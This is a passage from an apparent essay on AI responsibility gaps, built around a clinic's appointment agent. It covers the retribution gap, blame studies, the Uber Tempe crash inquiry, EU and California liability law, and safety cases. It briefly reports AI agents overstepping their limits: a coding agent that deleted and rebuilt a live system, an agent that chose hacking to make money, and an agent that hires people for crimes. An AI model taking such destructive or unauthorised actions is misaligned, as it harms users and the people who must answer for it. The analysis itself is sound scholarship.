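Suppose that in version 1 the clinic and the developer have told the patient everything they know and apologised for the delay, and an outside investigator has confirmed that nobody was at fault. She may still be angry and feel that someone ought to be punished for the four months she lost. Neither an explanation nor someone to blame would give her those months back. The patient in version 3 can blame a reckless developer, but what does that give her that the patient in version 1 lacks?

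### Danaher's retribution gap

According to Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), she has a desire that most people share and nobody who deserves to be its target. He argues roughly as follows:

1. When an agent causes harm, people want to blame and punish it, or whoever is responsible for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots do more on their own, they will cause more harm.
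3. So people will want to punish robots, or those who make them.
4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. If people are looking for someone who deserves punishment and no one does, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create retribution gaps.

Support for the first premise comes mainly from psychology. Every human society practises punishment, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to punish in proportion to guilt. Danaher cites the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people may say they favour deterrence but in practice punish according to what the offender deserves.

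Premise 4 relies on a demanding standard. Danaher thinks people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so the retribution gap is wider than the gap in blame. The supervisor in version 2 deserves reproach for dismissing an alert unread, but a single lapse is probably not gross negligence. In version 2 as well, then, a patient who wanted someone punished might be disappointed.

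Retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, can object to premise 5. If nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, and nothing is missing. Danaher accepts this. The gap he describes is between what people want and what justice allows, and he worries about what people will do when they don't get the punishment they want.

When no one can be blamed, people may punish a scapegoat. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for war crimes that his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher fears similar treatment for the managers of robotics companies if the law makes them answer for their robots as commanders answer for troops. People may also lose trust in courts that refuse to punish anyone, and take revenge themselves.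 Danaher adds that people may become more willing to listen to opponents of retribution, which some readers will consider an advantage.

Compensation doesn't satisfy this desire, because an insurance fund can pay the patient without anyone suffering for what happened. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) mentions Königs's reply that sanctions could satisfy the public's desire for justice even if their only purpose was to improve future conduct. That may be too hopeful. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and were not satisfied with fines on the banks.

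### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of Danaher's argument on 307 people in the United States (103), Japan (87) and Germany (117). Participants read a version of Sparrow's story, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. In some versions the pilot was an experienced human, and in others it was an AI system capable of making its own decisions. Participants then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

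Participants considered the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but in the United States and Germany its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. In Japan it was not clearly above or below the midpoint. In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, so the average rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions. If participants had thought that using an AI pilot left no one responsible, they could have given both the AI pilot and the general low ratings.

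This is good evidence that people look for someone to hold responsible, but weaker evidence that they want retribution, because the questions did not mention punishment. Kneer and Christen cite another experiment, by Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated a task to a machine instead of a person. People may say that a general is responsible and still punish him only lightly.

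A story in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) is closer to the clinic case because it involves an ordinary user and an AI system that carries out a task. The system hacks into bank accounts, and people lose money. British and American participants each read one of three versions, with just over 50 people per version, and rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user were to blame.

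| What happened | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The second row resembles the case of the clinic, which gave its agent a harmless goal without telling it how to reach that goal. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, but they still blamed the user a good deal for an innocent request. They blamed the user just as much in the third version, in which the user had chosen nothing. Participants probably disagreed more than the averages show. When Carro and Lagnado gave the second version to a separate group of 50 people, the user's average blame rating was 45 with a standard deviation of about 35, so some participants must have blamed the user heavily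 and others hardly at all.

In another of the experiments, the story also mentioned the system's developer. Participants judged the developer an important cause of the harm, and this lowered their ratings of the user as a cause but not their ratings of the AI. A clinic that wants to look less responsible might therefore benefit from drawing attention to the developer.

These studies measure what people demand after a harm, not what anyone owes. Participants were willing to blame AI systems, but hardly any philosopher thinks that present systems deserve blame, and an average rating does not refute the philosophers' arguments. People's ratings also depend on things unrelated to guilt. Danaher mentions experiments in which people held a robot less responsible if it looked less human or explained what it was doing. He warns that manufacturers could exploit this by designing robots that attract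 blame. A clinic might do the same by giving its agent a first name and a friendly face.

Surveys seem to matter more under Da Silva's definition, which measures a responsibility gap against robust intuitions about how much responsibility someone should bear. But the intuition that someone must be responsible for the patient's delay is robust only if respondents would still hold it after learning that everyone had taken due care. Neither study varied how careful the people in the story had been, so we do not know whether respondents would.

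### Whether the desire deserves satisfaction

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that a desire for retribution is not even evidence that retribution is justified. He adapts an argument by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman:

1. People feel that punishing a wrongdoer is right whether or not it does any good.
2. Anger produces this feeling, and anger evolved because punishing people had useful consequences, such as deterring them from doing harm.
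3. So people would have the feeling even if punishment had no value apart from its consequences.
4. So the feeling is no evidence that punishment has any such value.

Kraaijeveld denies that the feeling can justify retribution, though he allows that some other argument might. He thinks that acting on the feeling is dangerous when there is no one to blame. After Elaine Herzberg died in the Uber crash in Arizona, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to a different company, Waymo, and were a different model, presumably with different backup drivers. As Kraaijeveld admits, nobody can be sure that the attackers wanted revenge for Herzberg, but if they did, they took it on people who had nothing to do with her death.

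The evolutionary argument may prove too much. Parents' concern for their children presumably also evolved because of its effects, and few people conclude that this concern is no evidence of what children are owed. The argument is not needed in version 1, because retributivists already agree that no one there deserves to suffer. It matters more in version 3, where the developer is at fault and people can reasonably disagree about whether its managers' suffering would be good in itself.

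Kraaijeveld thinks that people are responsible for controlling their retributive feelings. He says they should use a technique from research on unconscious bias and rehearse a plan to think that retribution is not the appropriate response if they learn that a robot has caused harm and they cannot identify anyone to blame. But a patient in version 3 cannot identify anyone until the developer's test results come out, and if she talks herself out of her anger in the first week, she may never ask for them. It would be safer to plan to postpone judgment until someone has investigated. Kneer and Christen see a similar risk for whole societies, where people who grow used to retribution gaps may stop wanting to punish questionable conduct even when someone is responsible for it.

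### What blame is supposed to do

Blame may be valuable to the patient for reasons unrelated to suffering. Gogoshin surveys the purposes philosophers have proposed for blame, as does *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024). If an answer or a payment could achieve the same purposes, the patient in version 1 has lost less than she thinks.

If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, neither explanation nor compensation could give them what they deserve. Explaining oneself may be uncomfortable, but it isn't meant to be, and an insurer may pay the compensation. Altehenger and Menges reject the aim of making wrongdoers suffer, because they see nothing good in harming the guilty for its own sake. No one is guilty in version 1, so the patient loses nothing in this respect, whether or not Altehenger and Menges are right.

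Blame is also supposed to deter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Gogoshin discusses, argues that most people are rational enough to respond to threats of punishment but not good enough to do without them. In version 1, however, there was no carelessness to deter. A clear explanation will usually do more than blame to prevent further missed follow-ups, because other clinics can learn from it what to change. Having to compensate patients also gives a clinic a reason to watch its agent closely, even where nobody could prove that the clinic had been careless. Blame can get in the way of learning because, as Altehenger and Menges note, people often respond to it by looking for fault elsewhere.

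Others think blame is a way of prompting apology and repair. Miranda Fricker thinks it aims to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, so that both sides come to share an understanding of the wrong. Remorse is out of place if nobody did wrong. But the clinic can still acknowledge its part in the delay, as Kiener thinks it must, and compensation can cover the patient's lost earnings and extra treatment. Together, that answer and the compensation seem to give the patient most of what she could want from an apology prompted by blame.

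Scanlon treats blame as a change in a relationship. For example, someone whose friend betrays them stops confiding in that friend. The patient can make this sort of change without thinking that anyone has wronged her. She may stop trusting software with her appointments and insist on dealing with a receptionist.

Protest is harder to replace. By blaming someone, a victim puts on record that this person should not have treated her that way. The wrongdoer doesn't have to be listening, since people still protest against slaveholders who died long ago. Altehenger and Menges emphasise that protest is largely for the protesters and those who hear them. An answer from the clinic can't replace protest, because protest comes from the patient and the people on her side. Compensation can't replace it either, and the patient may even suspect that the clinic is paying her to keep quiet.

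People also use blame to show what they care about. Someone who reacts angrily to a racist joke lets its target know that they are not alone, and the reaction is convincing partly because such a quick response is hard to fake. If the clinic gives the patient a calm and complete explanation, she may think that nobody minded what happened to her.

### A reply to Kiener

Kiener asked defenders of the gap what blame would add if people reliably answered for harm. He thinks a fair and workable scheme for making them answer would create trust, encourage people to be careful, and treat everyone with respect.

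The best reply to him is that blame lets people protest, which is a purpose that answers don't fulfil. Suppose the developer in version 3 frankly explains that it knew about the fault and released the agent because a delay would have been expensive. That answer is complete, but the patient will still have a protest to make.

Kiener can accept this example, because he allows blame when an answer reveals a fault. A defender of the gap has to show that the patient needs to blame someone even when the answer reveals no fault. Altehenger and Menges suggest one way to do this, arguing that it can make sense to blame an AI system even if it is not blameworthy. If a self-driving car puts speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, pedestrians can stand up for themselves by protesting, whether or not the car understands them. On this view, the patient could protest by blaming the clinic's agent.

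But the pedestrians object to the priority given to speed, and they can say so without resenting the car. Similarly, the patient can say that no software should be allowed to cancel a follow-up merely because a sick person has not replied, and she can campaign for a rule against it. This puts on record that her health matters. Resenting the clinic's staff for disregarding her would put something false on record, since they took due care. A doctor who is visibly upset when telling her about the delay also shows that someone minds what happened to her, without being angry or accusing anybody.

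Another reply to Kiener is that answers are worth little unless whoever gives them can be blamed for lying. A developer that could lie to the patient without reproach would have less reason to tell her the truth. This is a good argument for keeping the practice of blame, but that practice requires only that people blame those who lie or are careless, not that they find a culprit for every harm.

The patient in version 1 therefore has less to complain about than the gap argument implies, if she knows she is in version 1. In this example, an outside investigator told her. Real patients may have only the clinic's word, and their anger may then partly reflect a reasonable suspicion that they are in version 3.

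### Gaps that might be welcome

Derk Pereboom, Gregg Caruso and Bruce Waller deny that people deserve blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, apart from any good that blaming them might do. They are optimistic that justice and close relationships would survive without this kind of desert. Gogoshin shares their optimism without relying on their views about free will. Gogoshin thinks AI leaves responsibility gaps but does not make matters significantly worse, because practices of blame and praise were already flawed and AI does not threaten what is valuable about them. Gogoshin counts Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) and Danaher among the few writers on these gaps who do not assume that responsibility is vital to society.

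If the sceptics are right, the developer in version 3 does not deserve to suffer, so the patient has no deserving culprit in either version 1 or version 3. Many people will find that hard to believe about a company that knowingly released a dangerous agent. Gogoshin agrees that a malicious wrongdoer should not simply get away with it, but thinks society can pursue justice without treating punishment as good in itself.

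Danaher's later argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* concerns tragic choices and does not depend on scepticism about blame. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, for example, may feel that she has failed the other, however well she chooses. People cope with such choices by convincing themselves that there was no real conflict, passing the decision to someone else, or making it themselves and living with the consequences. Passing it to another person usually only moves the burden. Danaher thinks that passing it to a machine can reduce the burden, but only if people accept that sometimes no one will be responsible for the result.

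He claims only that such gaps are sometimes welcome, and version 1 is not a good example of a welcome one. Nobody there faced a tragic choice, because someone could have phoned the patient before cancelling without failing anyone else. His argument fits better if the clinic has a single urgent appointment and two patients who need it, because letting software choose would spare the doctor from turning one of them away.

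Even then, somebody has to decide how the software ranks patients, and that decision may be as tragic as the doctor's, with consequences for far more people. Danaher acknowledges that some systems make the burden of tragic choices heavier. The doctor's relief also does nothing for the patient who loses the appointment. She may have no reason to blame anyone, but she can still ask how the software ranked her and why the clinic had only one appointment to give.

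## Inquiries and liability rules that do not depend on blame

The patient in version 1 could stop looking for a culprit because an outside investigator told her that nobody was at fault. Few patients have such an investigator, but airline passengers do, because states have long investigated air crashes through bodies that find out what happened and leave punishment and compensation to others.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

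Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for air accident investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent further accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", though courts may do so in separate proceedings. Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation, because people tell investigators less if a prosecutor may later read what they said.

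In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board follows the same principle for road accidents. The board states in the opening notice of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that it does not assign fault, and that federal law bars anyone from using any part of such a report as evidence in a civil action for damages. The bar does not cover the separate factual reports that investigators compile, so a bereaved family can still use the measurements and interviews, though it has to persuade the jury of the cause without the board's report. The statute also mentions only civil claims for damages, not criminal trials.

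Aviation has a similar rule for mistakes that people report before anyone gets hurt. Under what European law calls a "just culture", employers and authorities do not punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, but they still punish gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. If the clinic adopted this rule, it would probably protect a supervisor who admitted to dismissing alerts because hundreds of them were trivial, but it would not protect a developer that released an agent with a known and dangerous fault.

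The best-known evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. Controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year after the change. However, the same reform made reporting compulsory, so protection alone does not explain the increase. More reports also show only that people are more willing to speak up, which does not mean that flying has become safer.

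### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg, who died at the scene.

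The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It then listed contributing factors, most of which concerned Uber:

- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, without fully replacing it.
- In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
- It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the checks it did make over about ten months, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.
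- It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

The board attributed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision to an "inadequate safety culture". It also mentioned that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not oversee such tests sufficiently.

The criminal case was much narrower, and only the operator faced charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for charging Uber as a company. That November, when the board was about to publish its conclusions, the Arizona radio station KNAU (2019) reported that another prosecutor still had not decided whether to charge the operator. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

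### What each process tracked

The prosecutors were looking for someone whose guilt they could prove, so their case applied a demanding form of accountability. They had evidence against the operator. She was breaking a rule that Uber had taught her, and the board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A just culture might not have protected her either, because watching a show at the wheel is hard to call an honest mistake.

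The criminal case failed to make anyone answer for the arrangement she worked in. She pleaded guilty, so there was no trial at which lawyers could have questioned Uber's managers. Her position was like that of the supervisor in version 2, and the managers' was like that of whoever decided that one supervisor could review 600 actions a day.

The safety board mainly tracked causes and the duties that came with people's roles, but it also obtained some answers. Uber told investigators that it had removed the second operator so that it could test more cars, and that a new tablet had made the job simple enough for one person. Outsiders can judge these reasons, and the board concluded that the change had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do. Its finding about safety culture is close to a judgment of what the company cared about, and so to attributability. An inquiry can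 therefore criticise people severely without resenting or punishing anyone.

But Uber was answering to federal investigators, not to Herzberg's family. The inquiry also fell short of full public accountability, because the board can question a firm and publish its findings but cannot impose consequences. The board made recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety regulator, Arizona and an association of state vehicle officials. By then, Uber had restored the second operator and was leaving the Volvo's braking on. According to the board, 20 months after the crash Arizona had still not created a process for approving tests.

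Even an inquiry that assigns no blame may not get full candour. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. Streaming records and the tablet's data contradicted her. Nobody can be sure why she gave that account, but the board could not promise her that prosecutors would not blame her. Investigators of an AI agent can likewise check what people tell them against the agent's logs. They depend more on candour when they ask why a manager accepted a risk, because the manager may never have written down the reason.

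### Does a no-blame inquiry shield firms?

The Tempe crash gives this objection some support. The most damaging criticisms of Uber appear in the board's report, which Herzberg's family could not have shown to a civil jury. The family never needed to, because Uber settled with her husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash, long before the board had published anything.

The rule against assigning blame does not explain why Uber escaped prosecution. A prosecutor made that decision eight months before the board reached its conclusions, and the rule on civil damages would not have prevented a criminal case. Without the inquiry, the public would have known much less about Uber's part in the death. It is more sensible to have another body that can act on the facts than to turn the investigators into prosecutors.

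It also matters who conducts the inquiry. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may be true, but an outside board would also have asked why Amazon's approval rule for human engineers did not apply to the agent, and Amazon had little incentive to draw attention to that question.

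### Paying for defective software

The law can also compensate victims without finding fault. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object causes harm, courts normally trace the harm back to a person. They may hold a manufacturer liable for its product or an owner liable for an animal, even if neither was careless. If they cannot trace the harm to anyone, they treat it as an "act of god", and the victim bears the loss.

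The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, extends this kind of liability to software. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. A manufacturer must compensate people whom its defective product injures, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Matthias's lift maker could therefore not escape liability merely by pointing out that the lift had taught itself to behave that way.

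The clinic's patient would claim against the developer roughly as follows:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable form.
2. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.
3. The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
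4. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control.

The last defence is harder to establish than due care. If an unusual test would have revealed how the agent treats silence, the developer in version 1 may have to pay even though it had no particular reason to run that test. The patient will probably have most difficulty proving that the agent was defective. It was told to reduce missed appointments and did something that served that goal, so its behaviour may not count as an "obvious malfunction". One bad result does not prove that a product is defective, and the developer might argue that receptionists lose more follow-ups than its agent does.

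The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, namely death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If her cancer did not grow during the four months and she suffered only distress, she would probably receive nothing under the directive, although she could still reasonably ask for an explanation.

The directive also does not cover the clinic. It makes manufacturers liable, and in some cases importers and distributors, but not businesses that only use a product. The clinic would count as a manufacturer only if it had built the agent for its own use or substantially modified it. The developer cannot reduce what it owes by pointing to the carelessness of the clinic's supervisor in version 2. It could seek a reduction if the patient was at fault, and would very likely cite the messages she did not answer.

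The new rules will apply to products that enter the market or first go into use after 8 December 2026, as a correction published in May 2026 specifies. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so an agent that went into use at the clinic in 2025 would not be covered by the new rules. EU countries also have to write the rules into their own law. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Results will differ between countries. For example, Germany generally allows the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Finland does not.

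### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the patient with a claim against the clinic. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to deal with claims that depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. A patient who showed that the clinic had been careless would not have had to trace the effect of that carelessness through the model.

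The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and published the formal withdrawal that October. It said it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets out what companies must do before a harm occurs. For now, a patient who wants compensation from the clinic has to rely on national law.

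### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has taken a more limited step. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under the full text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, what they could foresee and other people's fault.

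Legislators acted before the forbidden defence had become a common problem. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which it had succeeded and only one prominent attempt, in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he applied, the airline refused, and later argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. Business groups objected that AB 316 might also exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the bill still allows other defences, which largely addresses their concern.

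Under AB 316, a defendant in California can no longer use Sparrow's argument that the machine made its own choice, but can still use Matthias's argument that nobody could predict what it would do, as a claim about foreseeability. So the law does not make anyone pay without fault. In version 1, a Californian clinic sued for negligence could not say "the agent did it", but it could show that it took due care, and would probably win.

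The table compares the likely results of a claim under the EU directive with those of a negligence claim in California, assuming that the delay injured the patient.

| | EU directive, against the developer | Negligence claim in California |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (due care) | Succeeds if the agent was defective and the defect was discoverable | Probably fails |
| Version 2 (dismissed alert) | Same as version 1, whatever the supervisor did | Probably succeeds against the clinic, as the supervisor's employer |
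| Version 3 (known fault) | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds against the developer |

### What payment settles

*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents AB 316, which Krell wrote, as a way to ensure "accountability" when AI causes harm. Neither AB 316 nor the EU directive can create accountability where it is missing, in the sense that matters to the gap argument. Paying compensation does not make a careful developer blameworthy, so anyone who believes that version 1 contains a gap in blame should believe that the gap remains after the developer pays.

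Payment relieves hardship, but it also moves the loss from a patient who had no say in the matter to a company that chose to sell the agent and profits from it. This can be fair even if the company did nothing wrong. The directive allows countries to use compensation schemes when no liable company can pay. The patient might receive just as much from a public fund of this kind, but the money would not come from the developer.

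On Kiener's view, the developer owes an answer even without fault, and payment also does not provide one. An insurer can pay a company's debt but cannot explain the company's decisions on its behalf. The directive's disclosure rules come closer, since they could force the developer to reveal what it had tested. But they help only someone who brings a plausible claim to court, and they produce evidence rather than a justification.

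Medsker and Virmani treat the Air Canada case as one in which accountability worked under very favourable conditions. The harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, the cause was simple and a competent tribunal was available. Moffatt also got a public ruling on the airline's excuse, which a quiet refund would not have given him.

Some writers want to extend liability without fault from compensation to punishment. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an AI agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. Those people may not know they are contributing to a crime, the user never asked for one, and the agent cannot have criminal intent. Krook proposes, among other reforms, making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That may deter some reckless uses of agents. But a criminal conviction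 also condemns a person, so it is much harder to justify than damages when the person did nothing wrong. If a risk is common knowledge, most users who ignore it are negligent, and the law could hold them liable for negligence instead of giving up the requirement of fault.

Liability without fault has a less obvious drawback in version 3. Because the directive compensates for losses and not for wrongdoing, a reckless developer may owe the patient no more than a careful one would. The patient can still bring a separate negligence claim under national law, but she needs some reason to suspect negligence first. If the developer offers her a full settlement before a court orders it to disclose anything, she may accept and go on believing that she is in version 1.

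## What developers and deployers would owe

The test result that proves the developer's recklessness in version 3 is in the developer's files, and a settlement does not give the patient access to it. Her other claims depend on the kind of responsibility, and her claims against the developer differ from those against the clinic that deployed the agent.

### What the developer owes

Attributability gives the patient almost nothing to claim from the company. Nobody owes a stranger a good character, and a person can judge a company callous without asking it for anything. But she can object if the company hides evidence of what its managers cared about. Minutes from the week of the release are better evidence of this than anything the managers say after a patient has been harmed, when everyone involved is likely to remember worrying about safety whether or not they did.

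Answerability is more demanding, and it applies to careful developers as much as to careless ones. The developer should be able to say what it tested, which tests the agent failed, why it released the agent anyway, and who decided. It can do this reliably only if someone wrote these things down before the release. In version 3, the entry on silence could have been short: "The agent cancels when a patient does not reply. We could make it ask a person first, but we decided not to because of the launch date." A manager who had to sign that entry might have decided differently.

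Developers and deployers should provide some of this information before anyone asks. Williams and colleagues distinguish information that the people running a system must provide unprompted ("push") from information that others must seek out ("pull"). Developers should push information about known failures, because a clinic that has never heard of the silence problem won't ask about it. An explanation of a single cancellation can usually wait for a request, since few of the agent's 600 daily actions will trouble anyone.

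The developer also owes a reply to people its product has harmed. It can usually do so through the clinic, which knows the patient and holds her records. The developer can fairly decline to publish the model to protect trade secrets, but that hardly justifies concealing that the model cancels appointments when patients don't respond.

Accountability depends on whether the developer fell below a reasonable standard of care. The exact standard for appointment agents is open to dispute, but parts of it seem clear. A careful developer tests its agent on situations the job is certain to include, such as patients not answering their messages. It fixes the dangerous failures it finds, or at least warns its customers, and it reads later complaints. The developer in version 3 fell below this standard by releasing the agent without fixing a dangerous failure, and did so again if it withheld the test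 result from the clinic. In version 1, by stipulation, nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, but a real developer would find that hard to claim if it had never tested its agent on patients who don't reply.

Moral fault and legal liability can also arise at different times. A patient normally has to suffer a loss before she can sue for negligence. Morally, the developer in version 3 was at fault on the day it released the agent, and would have been equally at fault if every silent patient had been healthy.

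### Answering in advance

A developer can set out its reasons before any harm occurs, in what engineers call a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" of a kind that other safety-critical industries already use. A safety case for the clinic's agent might go like this:

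1. **Claim:** no patient whom a doctor wants to see again will lose an appointment without a member of staff noticing in time.
2. **Argument:** the agent will rarely cancel such an appointment, and staff will catch the mistake when it does.
3. **Evidence about the agent:** tests with simulated patients, including some who do not reply because they are in hospital or have changed their number.
4. **Evidence about the staff:** a trial in which supervisors had to spot planted mistakes among 600 actions a day.
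5. **Limits:** the argument no longer holds if the developer changes the model or a clinic gives its supervisor more to check.

In version 3, the developer would have had to either report the silence test in the third part or leave it out, and leaving it out would have made the developer deceptive as well as reckless. In version 1, the safety case would have been honest but wrong, though the patient could at least have seen that the developer had looked for failures like hers.

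OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while OpenAI uses the model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. It also covers how the company responds to and discloses incidents.

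OpenAI both writes these documents and decides whether they are good enough, which is a drawback if they are to serve as answers. If Duff is right that people are always answerable *to* someone, a safety case needs a reader who can reject it. Outside readers also help because the people who write a safety case usually want the product to pass. The Nimrod Review (2009) examined the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the work.

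### What the law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 turn some of these moral demands into legal ones. The AI Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or policing, and systems that form part of regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates.

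| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks, document the system and make it keep logs (AI Act, Chapter III) | Developers of high-risk systems | Mainly regulators | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Report serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | National regulators | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployers of high-risk systems in Annex III | The person affected | Formally 2 August 2026 |
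| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | Developers | The person dealing with it | 2 August 2026 |
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risks (SB 53) | The largest developers | The public | 1 January 2026 |

Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with no exception for incident reports or explanations, so those duties formally begin then. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* likewise describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III. But Article 111(2), as amended, exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system now in use reached the market before that date, so it seems hardly anyone will owe a report or an explanation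 under these articles before December 2027.

The exemption may last much longer for some systems, because once a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, later units of the same unchanged model are exempt too. A private company could therefore buy such a system in 2029, and these duties would not apply. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

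Article 73 is still a good model of how to answer in stages. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting period starts when a developer knows of a potentially serious incident and finds that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The developer normally has at most 15 days to report, but it may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The clinic could likewise tell the patient promptly what it knows and what it is still trying to find out.

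The European Commission says that incident reporting will "ensure accountability". It must mean public accountability, since the reports go to regulators. Even these reporting arrangements are unfinished. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026, the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73, and only a few countries had told it whom to contact about the Act.

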